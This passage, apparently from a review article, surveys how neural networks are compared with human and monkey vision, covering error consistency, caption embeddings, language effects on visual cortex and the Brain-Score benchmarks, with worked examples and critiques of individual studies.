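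This gain doesn't show that people compare images with prototypes. The simplest prototype model, which gives every feature the same weight, did worse than the classifiers' probabilities in the 2019 version. The most flexible one fits a separate weight for each feature in each category to human choices, which means 4,560 weights for DenseNet's 456 features. Battleday and colleagues tested their models on images left out of the fitting, but much of the improvement still comes from adjusting the features to people's judgments, as it did when Peterson and colleagues reweighted features to predict similarity ratings.

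The fit doesn't settle the debate between prototype and exemplar models either. Decades of laboratory work with simple artificial shapes had favoured exemplar models. The 2019 version of the paper reported that prototype models did better on photographs, but the published version concludes only that the two perform comparably. Simulations suggest that the number of dimensions matters. When images differ along only a few dimensions, a complicated category may need the complicated boundary that an exemplar model can draw. With hundreds of dimensions, a simple boundary between two category averages often works just as well. Classifiers are also trained to make categories separable by simple boundaries, which favours prototype models, although the two models also did about equally well on pixels and hand-designed features.

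### Error consistency

Fifty answers per image are expensive. Many studies have only a few people, each of whom sees an image once. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann proposed a measure for such data in *Beyond accuracy* (2020). Error consistency marks every answer as right or wrong and asks how often two observers are both right or both wrong, compared with what their accuracies alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

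Suppose two observers each label 200 images and get 90% right. If their errors are unrelated, both are right on 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of the images and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, so they should agree on 82%. If they agree on 85%, κ is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.17. Each observer makes 20 errors, and they both err on five of the same images, compared with the two expected by chance.

A κ of 1 means that two observers fail on exactly the same images, 0 means that their errors overlap no more than chance, and a negative value means that they overlap less than chance. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) explain in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that, for observers of equal accuracy, we would expect a κ of 0.17 if the second copied the first on 17% of the images and answered independently on the rest.

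When accuracies differ, κ can't reach 1. A person who is right on 90% of images and a network that is right on 60% can both be right or both be wrong on at most 70%. Their expected agreement is 58%, so κ can be at most (0.70 − 0.58) / 0.42, or 0.29. If just one of them is always right, κ is 0 whatever the other does. A network can therefore score as less human because it is more accurate than people.

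Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to people and 52 networks in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021). The people and networks sorted photographs into 16 categories. The researchers had distorted the photographs in 17 ways, for example by adding noise or removing colour. People's errors matched other people's errors more closely than any network's errors did. The closest network was a vision transformer trained with CLIP's method. Some of the gap is due to differences in accuracy. Klein and colleagues show that pairs of people were closer in accuracy than pairs of a person and a network.

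### How uncertain the values are

A few images can change κ a great deal. In the example with 200 images, if the observers shared two more errors but each still made 20 in total, κ would rise from 0.17 to 0.28. Klein and colleagues estimated this uncertainty by bootstrapping: thousands of times, they drew a new set of trials at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and recalculated κ. The middle 95% of the results gives a confidence interval.

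With 400 trials, the interval is about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the difference Geirhos and colleagues found between people and networks. Averaging over many distortions narrows the interval. When Klein and colleagues reanalysed the 2021 data, the gap between people and networks remained, but no network's interval was clearly separate from its neighbours' in the ranking. Among the networks on Brain-Score, which includes the same behavioural data, any of the top ten could have been second best. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer, at an accuracy of around 75%, so that there are enough errors to compare.

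### When networks become more accurate than people

Networks now train on web collections that already contain blurred and noisy photographs, so the distortions in older tests may no longer be new to them. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder test with six artificial distortions that hardly ever occur online, such as rebuilding a photograph from small pieces of other pictures or covering it with stickers. Each distortion has five strengths. Nineteen students classified 11,400 of the images in a laboratory, and 58 networks classified the full set.

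The students averaged 47.0% correct and the best of them reached 55.2%, while the best network reached 67.5%. The chatbot models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 54.1% and 50.2%. The networks' advantage was largest when the distortion hid parts of the object or changed the lighting. When stickers covered about two thirds to nine tenths of the object, the best network got 53.4% of the images right, against 35.7% for the best student. Li and colleagues suspect that the networks used what remained of the background.

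Li and colleagues give two ranges for the error consistency between networks and students, 0.15 to 0.45 and 0 to 0.4. They conclude that networks have become more accurate without becoming more human-like. The reliance on background supports this, but the error consistency values are hard to interpret. Each image received only one human answer, so the values can't be compared with the error consistency between two people on the same images. The difference in accuracy also limits error consistency (κ), which can't exceed about 0.60 when the two accuracies are 67.5% and 47.0%.

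Another problem is that Li and colleagues compared each network with a single list of all the human answers, which mixes lightly and heavily distorted images. This pushes the κ values up. Suppose two observers are each right on 90% of the easy half and 30% of the hard half, and their errors within each half are unrelated. They agree on 82% of the easy images and 58% of the hard ones, or 70% overall. Their overall accuracy is 60%, so the agreement expected by chance is 52%, and κ is 0.38. That score is entirely due to both observers finding heavy distortion difficult.

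### Comparing errors at matched difficulty

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, avoid this problem by keeping levels of difficulty apart. They reanalysed the data that Geirhos and colleagues had collected. The settings of a blur and of a noise filter aren't comparable, so they graded each distortion by how far it lowered human accuracy:

Δ = (mean for distorted images − mean for undistorted images) / standard deviation for undistorted images

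Accuracy was averaged after a logit transformation, ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The scores fell into four groups, for images that were nearly normal, moderately hard, very hard, or so distorted that people were guessing. The ranking of networks leaves out the last group because guesses aren't evidence of what people see.

They also counted how often two observers give the same wrong label when both are wrong. Error consistency ignores this, since it counts a dog labelled "cat" and the same dog labelled "chair" only as errors. Xu and colleagues averaged the two measures and divided each network's agreement with people by the agreement between people.

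Which networks best matched people depended on how hard the images were. On moderately hard images, networks trained on images paired with text (several versions of CLIP and the related model BLIP) and convolutional networks such as VGG matched people better than vision transformers did. On very hard images, the transformers matched people about as well as the image-text networks, and the convolutional networks did worse than both. Under heavy blur or noise, the convolutional networks' error consistency with people was close to zero. At both levels of difficulty, people agreed with each other much more than any network agreed with them.

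The finding that rankings depend on difficulty is better supported than the explanation based on network design, because the families also differ in their training data and the "transformer" family includes EfficientNet, a convolutional network. Each condition had only four human participants, so Klein and colleagues' warning about small differences between networks applies here too.

### Learning to label and learning what images look like

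Training may explain some of these differences better than design. Classifiers learn discriminatively, meaning they learn to predict the label from the image, while generative models learn which images are likely to occur. Some generative models have made more human-like errors than classifiers, but the two usually also differ in size and training data. Removing fine detail from a classifier's input can also give it part of the generative models' advantage.

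Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, changed only the balance between the two kinds of learning. Their networks, called joint energy-based models, use the same label scores for both. High scores relative to one another make a label probable, and high scores overall make the image itself probable. Training maximises

α × (generative term) + (1 − α) × (discriminative term)

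after rescaling the generative term so that neither swamps the other. With α at 0 the network is an ordinary classifier, and with α at 1 it learns only about images. They trained networks at 11 settings and compared them with people on six benchmarks.

One benchmark used human choices from Battleday and colleagues and scored the match by cross-entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of people who choose label i and qᵢ is the network's probability for it. A lower score means a closer match. If 70% of people answer "dog" and 30% "cat", a network that gives dog a probability of 0.99 and cat 0.01 scores 1.39, while one that gives 0.7 and 0.3 scores 0.61. Accuracy would not distinguish the two networks, because "dog" is the top label for both. The best match came at α = 0.8, without any training on the human answers.

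The best setting for error consistency on distorted images was near the middle of the range. It still scored below large image generators such as Stable Diffusion, which had far more training data and also learned from text.

On all six benchmarks, the best setting lay between the two extremes. This is weaker evidence for mixed training than it may appear, because a network at α = 1 has never learned to categorise and was bound to do badly on tests that require a label. Also, if the best of the 11 settings were picked at random on each of six independent benchmarks, it would fall between the extremes on all six about 30% of the time. Mixed networks also did better than ordinary classifiers on every benchmark, which is more convincing evidence. However, the best α ranged from 0.3 to 0.8, so no single setting was the most human-like on every benchmark.

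### Learning new categories

All these experiments use categories that people already know. In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2024), Demircan and colleagues instead had people learn new ones. In one task, people learned from feedback which of two categories each image belonged to, and in another they learned how much reward went with each image. The researchers gave the same examples to simple learning models built on the features of 86 networks, then tested how well each model predicted people's choices as they learned.

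People and models both picked up the relevant properties within a few trials. Networks trained on more data predicted people's choices better, and image-text contrastive networks, which tend to have the largest training sets, were among the best. Demircan and colleagues also tested three feature sets that other researchers had adjusted to match human judgments. These predicted learning no more reliably than the original features, so features that match people better on one task don't necessarily do so on another.

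## Captions: what describing an image adds

A caption can include details that the label "dog" leaves out, such as whether the dog is asleep, where it is and who is with it. If people compare pictures partly by what is happening in them, captions should predict their judgments better than labels do, and perhaps their brain responses too.

Studies of this idea compare people with four different things, which are easy to confuse:

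| Compared with people | What looks at the image | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Internal features of a captioning network | The captioning network | Few direct tests |
| Captions that a network writes, embedded by a language model | The captioning network | A few studies, with conflicting results |
| Captions that people write, embedded by a language model | A person | Several studies of similarity judgments and brain responses |
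| Features of an image-text contrastive network such as CLIP | The contrastive network | Many studies of both |

When people write the captions, a close match with human judgments shows that the captions preserve what matters to people about the image, but not that any network sees images the way people do.

### Inside a captioning network

Captioning networks often join an image network to a language model. ClipCap, for example, learns to convert CLIP's representation of a photograph into input from which the language model GPT-2 generates a caption. If the internal features of such a network match human judgments, the match could come from CLIP, the language model or the caption training.

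*Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing* (2024) compares brain responses with the internal features of LLaVA and IDEFICS2, two general-purpose models that generate text about images. In some comparisons, models that combine images and text matched brain responses better than their text-only counterparts. In others, LLaVA and IDEFICS2 did no better than Llama 3 and Mistral, the language models they are built on, but two older models, VisualBERT and LXMERT, beat the text-only model BERT. These older models encode images and text together but don't write sentences, so the ability to write about an image doesn't seem to be what improves the match.

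Behavioural evidence is just as limited. Muttenthaler and colleagues' retraining study included only one captioning network, and before retraining it matched human judgments at category boundaries much less closely than the classifiers and image-text networks did. Du and colleagues' results for Qwen2-VL suggest that features from the visual part alone may also understate what such a model can do.

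### Human captions in place of similarity ratings

Interest in human captions came partly from a practical problem. Rating every pair of 50,000 images would take about 1.25 billion comparisons, but describing each image takes only 50,000 descriptions, or a few times that if several people describe each one. Marjieh, van Rijn and colleagues (2022), in *Words Are All You Need?*, tested whether descriptions could replace the ratings. They used three of Peterson and colleagues' image sets (animals, furniture and vegetables) and proceeded as follows:

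1. Several people wrote captions for each photograph.
2. A language model turned each caption into an embedding, and the researchers averaged the embeddings for each photograph.
3. The cosine similarity of two averages served as the predicted similarity of the two photographs.
4. The researchers correlated these predictions with people's ratings of all 7,140 pairs in each set.

They also collected tags, which are single words or short phrases such as "striped" or "herd animal". Each participant rated the tags that earlier participants had given, flagged irrelevant ones and added any that were missing. After ten or more rounds, animal photographs averaged about eight tags and vegetable photographs about three.

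For comparison, Marjieh and colleagues tested 611 pretrained networks, 569 of them for images and the rest for sound or video. As a group, the text-based methods predicted people's ratings better than the networks did. The best family of image networks, Swin vision transformers, had an average correlation of 0.66 with the ratings. VGG-16 reached 0.58 and CLIP's image features 0.50. Although CLIP was trained on hundreds of millions of captions, its image features showed no sign of the advantage that embedded captions had.

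Combining caption embeddings with image features gave the best predictions, better than either source alone, so the two must capture partly different aspects of similarity. For each photograph, the researchers joined the caption embeddings end to end with the features of the five best image networks. They used the ratings for 20 images to fit a single weight for the captions. They had chosen the five networks by their scores on the same ratings, which may explain some of the gain. Combining CLIP's image and text halves did no better than combining separately trained image and language models.

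Descriptions also predicted people's ratings better than category labels did. For 100 video clips of human activities, tags correlated with the ratings at 0.74, compared with 0.64 for the official activity labels. A single well-rated tag per clip correlated at only 0.35, so much of the benefit came from having several tags.

These results partly reflect choices people made when describing the images. Someone who writes "striped" or "herd animal" has decided that stripes and herds are worth mentioning, and the same properties probably influence how alike two animals seem. Consistent with this, *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2025) reports that people's similarity judgments of scenes have much the same structure as their judgments of the scenes' captions.

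Text does not always predict human judgments better than images do, however. Marjieh and colleagues also gave GPT-3, an early large language model, pairs of tag lists and asked it to rate their similarity. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.62, slightly below the best image networks. But GPT-3 used text alone and needed human ratings of only 12 image pairs as examples.

### Captions that networks write

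Marjieh and colleagues also tested whether captions written by networks could replace people's descriptions. They took captions from three off-the-shelf models and embedded them with the same language model as before. The average correlation with people's ratings was only 0.29. One of the three models had been tuned to answer questions about images instead of describing them, so the average doesn't reflect captioning networks alone.

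Newer models do far better. Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, asked five vision-language models for factual descriptions of at most two sentences. The human captions came from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes that online workers had described. Besides length, the researchers measured how predictable each caption's wording was, using perplexity:

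perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of words, and pᵢ is the probability that a language model assigns to word i given the words before it. If every word has a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. Lower perplexity means more predictable wording, which the researchers treat as a sign of fluency.

| Who or what wrote the captions | Average number of words | Average perplexity |
|---|---|---|
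| People (COCO) | 11 | 134 |
| Phi-4 | 11 | 50 |
| LLaVA OneVision | 13 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 28 | 19 |
| Pixtral | 31 | 15 |
| Molmo | 37 | 13 |

Bavaresco and colleagues embedded all the captions with five language models trained only on text. Two of these, Qwen3 Embedding and KaLM Embedding, are text embedders, models trained further on tasks such as finding passages with similar meanings. The human data came from eight people who had each arranged 100 of the scenes on a screen by similarity.

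With either text embedder, captions by Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL matched people's arrangements better than any of the image features did. The image features came from self-supervised, ImageNet-trained and CLIP-trained versions of ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Pixtral's captions, embedded with Qwen3, came close to the lower bound of the noise ceiling. Human captions matched the arrangements less well than machine captions did.

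The scoring method probably helped the captions somewhat. The researchers reported the best layer for each participant, choosing from more than 40 layers in KaLM but only a handful in ResNet-50. They also didn't test image features that others had adjusted to fit human judgments, such as DreamSim's.

The low score for human captions is also easy to explain, because Bavaresco and colleagues used only one of COCO's five captions for each image, picked at random. When they averaged all five in their brain analysis, human captions did about as well as single machine captions. A hurried worker may leave out something important, and averaging over several workers reduces that risk. So the study doesn't show that machines describe what people notice better than people do.

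Captioning networks surely improved between 2022 and 2026, but the two studies also used different pictures and different language models. Each of Marjieh and colleagues' image sets contains one broad kind of object, and a caption such as "a bird on a branch" fits many animal photographs equally well. The everyday scenes in COCO differ more from one another, so even a short caption can distinguish most of them.

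### Captions that work for networks but not for people

A caption can be useful to another network and nearly useless to a person, even if it reads like ordinary English. In *Communication breakdown*, Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues (2022) used sets of ten very similar frames from the same video scene. Given a caption, a person or the network CLIP had to pick the frame it described, so a guess would be right 10% of the time. CLIP picked the frame whose representation best matched the caption's. ClipCap wrote one caption per target frame without seeing the other nine. The people who wrote the human captions saw all ten frames and tried to single out the target.

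On the full set of 1,872 targets, CLIP picked the right frame 27.9% of the time with ClipCap's captions and 17.4% of the time with human captions. To compare CLIP with people, Dessì and colleagues took all 522 targets that CLIP had found with ClipCap's captions and added 522 that it had missed. CLIP's accuracy with ClipCap's captions is therefore exactly 50% on this subset because of how they chose it. Thirty-six people then attempted the same 1,044 targets:

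| Who picks the frame | With human captions | With ClipCap's captions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 54.3% | 12.8% |
| CLIP | 16.3% | 50.0% |

The subset contains every caption that had worked for CLIP, so the 50.0% overstates how well CLIP usually does. People still did little better than guessing on the subset, and the way it was selected doesn't explain why.

The captions were often vague or odd, such as "A person holding a water bottle with a dog in it." Small changes in wording may still have carried information. ClipCap nearly always produced at least two different captions when the targets were neighbouring frames from a scene. In a harder test with only the target and its two closest frames, CLIP was right 48.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance.

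ClipCap and the network that picked the frames both used CLIP's image encoder. A quirk in how CLIP represents a frame could therefore affect the caption's wording and help CLIP find the same frame again, even if it meant nothing to a person. Dessì and colleagues tested only this pair of networks and don't know how CLIP uses the captions.

Bavaresco and colleagues' results are less open to this explanation because their language models were trained only on text and shared no image encoder with the captioning models. But the captioning models also contain language models, which may share wording patterns with the embedders. Asking people to judge similarity from the machine-written captions alone would show whether they get the same information from the words as the embedders do, but nobody did this.

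### Predicting brain responses from captions

Captions also predict how the brain responds to a picture, even when the person viewing it never reads them. In *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025) used the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains fMRI responses from eight people who viewed thousands of COCO scenes. The participants' only task was to say whether they had seen each scene before. The researchers embedded the human-written captions with MPNet, a language model tuned for whole sentences, and compared the embeddings with the brain responses using RSA and linear predictivity.

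The embeddings predicted responses across much of the higher visual cortex. The fitted model also worked for sentences that weren't captions for any picture in the experiment. It predicted stronger activity in areas known to respond most to faces and bodies when the sentences were about people, and in areas that respond most to places when they were about landscapes. The researchers also worked in reverse, estimating an embedding from a person's brain responses and finding the closest match among 3.1 million captions. The matching caption often described the scene well.

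Doerig and colleagues compared full captions with simpler descriptions to find out which part of a caption mattered. Full captions matched the higher visual areas better than a list of the object categories in the scene, the caption's nouns or verbs alone, or an average of separate embeddings for each word in the caption. The researchers conclude that the way the language model integrates the words matters.

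MPNet hardly uses word order. Its embeddings of scrambled captions correlated at 0.91 with those of the originals and matched brain activity about as well. "A dog chases a man" and "a man chases a dog" contain the same words, so these embeddings are poorly suited to testing whether visual cortex represents who is chasing whom. The advantage of full captions over averaged word embeddings seems to come from processing the words together, whatever their order.

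Caption embeddings need a person to describe each image, so they can't explain how the brain gets from an image to a description. Doerig and colleagues therefore trained a network to produce the embedding from the pixels. *Semantic scene descriptions as an objective of human vision* (2022), an earlier version of the study, describes a ten-layer network with recurrent connections, which let later layers influence earlier ones. They trained it on COCO images that the participants had not seen. It outputs an embedding of 512 numbers, whereas a captioning network outputs a sentence.

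The trained network matched brain responses better than the caption embeddings it was trained to reproduce. It reproduced them imperfectly, and the visual information it retained apparently helped. It also matched brain responses better than a network trained to list the object categories in the same images. This comparison is cleaner than most because the training target changed while the pictures stayed the same. But captions contain more information than lists of objects, so the comparison can't separate the effect of language from that of a more detailed target. According to the 2025 version, networks trained this way matched the brain better than many leading alternatives trained on far more data.

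Bavaresco and colleagues extended this work to machine-written captions, using 906 of the same scenes and studying visual areas that respond most strongly to faces, bodies or places. Human captions, again one per image, were the least predictive on the linear measure. The best machine captions raised the estimated correlation from 0.29 to 0.31 in face areas, from 0.34 to 0.37 in body areas and from 0.32 to 0.36 in place areas. Phi-4's captions were as short as the human ones but more fluent, and they did slightly better, so length wasn't the only reason for the improvement.

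The choice of language model had a more consistent effect than the choice of caption. The two text embedders generally did better than BERT and the two next-word predictors, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1. Image features still did slightly better than the best captions on linear predictivity in all three areas. On RSA the two were about level, and each accounted for less than half of the explainable variance. RSA also gave one contrary result in place areas, where, with Qwen3 as the embedder, most machine captions matched the brain less well than human captions did.

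### Whether language shapes visual cortex

Captions describe the visible world, so captions and networks trained on them could predict visual responses even in a brain that had never learned a language. Such predictions therefore don't show that language has shaped the visual cortex, although it may have. For example, a person who has learned the words "hammer" and "nail" might come to see the two objects as more closely related.

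*Better models of human high-level visual cortex* (Wang, Kay and colleagues, 2023) made an influential case for the benefits of language. But CLIP differs from older networks in its training data as well as in its use of language. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Combined evidence from artificial neural networks and human brain-lesion models* that the advantage shrank when Wang and colleagues compared a CLIP-style network with one that had learned from the same 15 million images without text. The remaining advantage was mostly in brain areas that respond to bodies and faces, perhaps because captions often mention what people are doing together. Bavaresco and colleagues summarise a large comparison of networks by Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024) as finding that training images mattered more than the learning objective.

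Monkeys offer a more direct test because they have no language. Conwell, McMahon and colleagues (2025), in *Monkey See, Model Knew*, showed 1,000 COCO scenes to six macaques with implanted electrodes and used existing fMRI data from four people who had seen the same scenes. They reasoned that if language models predict visual responses because language has reshaped human vision, the same models should fail on monkeys. These are the average correlations between predicted and actual responses:

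| Region | Vision-only networks | Language models given captions | Image-text networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human high-level visual cortex | 0.365 | 0.332 | 0.365 |
| Macaque IT cortex | 0.441 | 0.338 | 0.415 |
| Human early visual cortex | 0.335 | 0.178 | 0.333 |
| Macaque early visual cortex (one animal) | 0.341 | 0.107 | 0.348 |

Language models predicted the monkeys' IT responses about as well as they predicted the human ones. The models did much worse in early visual cortex, so they don't simply fit any data. The vision-only networks had learned without labels or text, and adding text to the training did not substantially improve predictions for either species.

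To find what was specific to the human responses, Conwell and colleagues also predicted them from the macaque responses, the best vision-only network and the best language model together, then divided the explained variance among the three. The macaque responses shared 67% of this variance with at least one of the models. The vision network alone accounted for another 18.4%, and the language model alone for 14.6%. If language were the main difference between the species, the language model should have accounted for more than the vision network.

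This is strong evidence that a good prediction alone doesn't show an effect of language, but weaker evidence that language has no effect on human vision. Vision-only networks led language models by about 0.10 in monkeys but by only 0.03 in people, so language models did relatively better on the human data. This might be because the main monkey analysis covered the first 150 milliseconds after a picture appeared, whereas fMRI signals build up over seconds and can include later feedback from other brain regions. Another possible reason is that the monkeys had seen far fewer kinds of scene in their lives.

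Chen and colleagues looked for an effect of language inside the human brain. They compared three networks with the same ResNet-50 design: CLIP, an ImageNet classifier and MoCo, which learns from images alone. To isolate what only CLIP captured, they used partial correlation, which removes what other networks also predict. With a single other network, the formula is

partial r = (r_CB − r_CM × r_MB) / √((1 − r_CM²)(1 − r_MB²))

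where C is CLIP, M is MoCo and B is the brain. If CLIP correlates with the brain at 0.20, MoCo with the brain at 0.15 and the two networks with each other at 0.50, the partial correlation is 0.125 / 0.856, or about 0.15.

CLIP captured something extra in all four fMRI datasets, including one from 32 people who had been deaf from an early age and named pictures in sign language. The extra part was stronger in the left half of the brain, where most people's language areas lie, in three datasets but not in the fourth, which had only three participants. The preprint, *Language modulates vision* (2025), had reported a clear leftward bias for those three people, but it disappeared in the published version, so that part of the argument depends on details of the analysis.

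Chen and colleagues studied 33 people whose strokes had spared the visual cortex but damaged its connections with language areas to varying degrees. In the scanner, the patients saw grey pictures of 14 fruits and vegetables and judged whether each was normally red. A different kind of scan measured how intact the connections were. Patients with more damage between the left visual cortex and the left angular gyrus, a region that helps to combine meanings, had visual responses that resembled CLIP's representation less and MoCo's more. After controlling for the total amount of damage, the partial correlation between how intact this connection was and how closely the responses resembled each model's representation was 0.41 for CLIP and −0.51 for MoCo. Connections to the right angular gyrus showed no such relation.

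CLIP's larger training set can't explain why its match varied from patient to patient, since every patient's responses were compared with the same network. This makes the study more informative than one that only ranks networks. But the evidence is statistically fragile. Chen and colleagues tested connections to six language areas without correcting for the number of tests, and only the angular gyrus gave a significant result (p = 0.020). If none of the six had a real relation and the tests were independent, at least one would produce a p-value that low about 11% of the time. The study also used only 14 pictures, which form 91 pairs. And it compared different patients instead of the same people before and after a stroke, so other damage near the connection could explain the result.

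The two sets of findings are compatible if most of the organisation of visual cortex develops without language and language adjusts it in people. Chen and colleagues describe language as neither necessary nor sufficient for activity in this part of the brain, citing the similar organisation in monkeys and in networks trained without labels. They offer two explanations for the patients' results. Language areas may influence visual responses from moment to moment, so that cutting the connection removes the influence at once, or the visual cortex may have reorganised itself in the months after the stroke. Scans from the first days after a stroke could help distinguish these explanations, because reorganisation takes time.

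## Predicting neural responses, and the Brain-Score benchmarks

By the early 2010s, neuroscientists had fairly accurate models of V1, the first area of the visual cortex, where many neurons respond to edges at a particular angle. Signals pass from V1 through areas V2 and V4 to IT cortex, but models of V4 and IT were much less accurate. In 2014, three studies reported that networks built to recognise objects resembled IT cortex more closely than earlier models did. These results supported the idea that a system trained to recognise objects will develop features like the brain's, even if nobody fits it to brain data. Researchers have since tested whether this still holds as networks become more accurate, and whether the resemblance depends on training for recognition.

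### Recognition and IT cortex in 2014

Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, recorded from 168 sites in monkey IT cortex while the animals viewed 5,760 pictures of objects from eight categories, such as boats and faces. Each object appeared at a random size, angle and position against an unrelated background. They then ran nearly 6,000 small networks on the same pictures. For each network, they measured how well a simple classifier could identify the category from the network's output, and how well a weighted sum of its outputs predicted each IT site's response to new pictures.

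The researchers drew these small networks' weights at random, rather than training them on images, and varied 57 design settings, such as the number of layers. Among about 2,000 networks with random settings, recognition performance correlated at 0.55 with the ability to predict IT. When a search procedure picked settings that improved recognition, the correlation rose to 0.78. The best networks from that search predicted IT as well as networks selected for predicting it.

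Yamins and colleagues then built a larger network, using other objects and backgrounds to guide the search. Its top layer explained 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT responses, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model, and its middle layers predicted V4 well. A hypothetical observer that knows every picture's category predicted IT better than chance but much less well than the network did, so the network must have captured something about IT responses besides category.

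Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, compared how well categories can be read from network features and from IT responses. The recordings came from only 168 sites and were noisy, so to make the comparison fair, they limited the networks to 168 features and added matching noise. On 1,960 pictures, the newest networks, including AlexNet, did as well as IT cortex, while older biologically inspired models did far worse. Cadieu and colleagues said it was still unknown whether the networks relied on mechanisms like those of the primate visual system.

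The third study, *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2014), used RSA, at first without fitting. It compared 37 model representations with human fMRI and monkey recordings for the same pictures. In both species, IT separates animate from inanimate things and groups human faces with animal faces. Models trained without labels missed both patterns. AlexNet partly captured them and came closest to IT, but still fell short of the noise ceiling. The researchers reached the ceiling only after adding features they had trained on other images to pick out animate things, faces and bodies.

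They suggested that training on labels might be necessary for an IT-like representation, but newer networks trained without labels predict IT well, as the macaque recordings in *Monkey See, Model Knew* showed. In 2014, most of the models that didn't use labels were small or hand-designed, so AlexNet also had the advantage of 1.2 million training images and more layers.

### Matching stages in space and time

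If a network processes images in stages like the brain's, its early layers should match early activity near the back of the brain, and its later layers should match later activity further forward. Cichy, Khosla and colleagues (2016) tested this with an eight-layer classifier in *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics*, the published version of the fMRI and MEG study of 118 photographs.

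The fMRI results fitted the prediction. Early layers matched only regions at the back of the brain, while later layers matched regions further forward. For the MEG data, the researchers found the moment at which each layer's dissimilarity table matched the brain's best, then correlated that moment with the layer's position in the network. They did the same for four control networks with the same design:

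| Network | Correlation between layer number and time of best match |
|---|---|
| Trained to recognise objects | 0.35 |
| Trained to recognise scenes | 0.44 |
| Untrained, with random weights | −0.60 |
| Trained on photographs with randomly assigned labels | −0.01 |
| Trained on images of noise | −0.04 |

Only the two networks trained on real categories had their layers in the right order. Even for the object network, the relation was modest and came entirely from the last four layers. The representations of all the control networks still correlated with brain activity to some degree, and in V1 the untrained network's correlated more strongly than the trained one's. A significant correlation with brain activity is therefore not evidence that a network has learned anything brain-like.

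### How much comes from training and how much from fitting

In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021) estimated these contributions using fMRI responses from 24 people to 62 pictures. They compared nine network designs, from the 8-layer AlexNet to a 201-layer DenseNet, each with random weights and again after training on ImageNet. They scored each version with and without fitting it to the brain data.

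To fit a network, they summarised each layer with 100 components, each a weighted sum of the layer's features. They reweighted the components to match human IT responses, then gave each layer its own weight. They tested the fitted network on pictures and people left out of the fitting.

With training, the networks accounted for 57% more of the explainable variance, and fitting improved the match by a further 124%. Storrs and colleagues concluded that learning to label ImageNet gives networks useful features, but not in the proportions found in IT. Peterson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about human similarity ratings.

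After training and fitting, all nine designs matched IT about equally well, although they differed greatly as classifiers. The best classifier left the right label out of its top five guesses for 4.9% of ImageNet images, compared with 20.9% for AlexNet. A fitted score may therefore be of little use for judging which design is most like the brain.

### What Brain-Score covers

The early studies used different pictures, recordings and methods, so their scores were hard to compare. Brain-Score runs many networks through the same tests. It began as Martin Schrimpf's doctoral project, according to MIT's *Brain-Score* page, and MIT now develops it with the Swiss university EPFL. In *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence*, Schrimpf (2020) argues that the field will progress faster if models have to account for many experiments at once, and that no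 single laboratory could organise this.

*How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (2024) describes the results as a table with one row per network and one column per test. The neural columns cover V1, V2, V4 and IT. The behavioural columns compare networks' image classifications with those of people or monkeys, using measures such as error consistency. Other columns record technical properties, such as ImageNet accuracy, that don't count towards the final score.

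According to Brain-Score's *Integrative Benchmarks* page, the leaderboard ranks networks by their average score across all the neural and behavioural benchmarks, of which there are now dozens. In 2019 the overall score was the average of four numbers, for V4, IT, behaviour and the timing of IT responses, so scores from different years aren't comparable.

Averaging also gives more influence to benchmarks on which networks differ a lot. Suppose one network scores 0.50 on IT and 0.60 on behaviour, and another scores 0.52 and 0.30. The first has the higher average, 0.55 compared with 0.41, although it predicts IT slightly less well. The leaderboard therefore also lists each benchmark separately, and those scores are more useful to anyone interested in one brain area.

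DenseNet-169, ResNet-101 and CORnet-S led the first ranking, in the 2018 preprint *Brain-Score*. None accounted for all the predictable variation in the data. CORnet-S, whose designers had used Brain-Score to guide their choices, led again in *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2019). CORnet-S has four parts, named after V1, V2, V4 and IT, and three of them process their own output again before passing it on. Across variants of the design, this recurrence was the best predictor of both Brain-Score and ImageNet accuracy.

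Klein and colleagues reanalysed the behavioural data and showed that small differences in rank mean little. According to the Brain-Score software's documentation, researchers can run only some of the benchmarks on their own computers and have to submit their network for the rest. This makes it harder to tune a network to the tests.

### From 168 recording sites to one number

Kubilius and colleagues describe the method for one IT benchmark using 2,560 pictures. A version with 3,200 pictures works as follows:

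1. Monkeys see each picture, an object on an unrelated background, for 100 milliseconds. Electrodes record from 168 IT sites, and the response is the average activity from 70 to 170 milliseconds after the picture appears. Each site thus has 3,200 numbers.
2. The network processes the same pictures. The activations of one layer, reduced to 1,000 components, serve as predictors.
3. A regression finds weights that predict each site's responses to 90% of the pictures (2,880) and then predicts its responses to the other 320. This happens ten times, so that each picture is in the test set once.
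4. For each site, the predicted responses are correlated with the recorded ones. The median of the 168 correlations is the raw score.
5. Dividing the raw score by the noise ceiling, 0.82, gives the final score.

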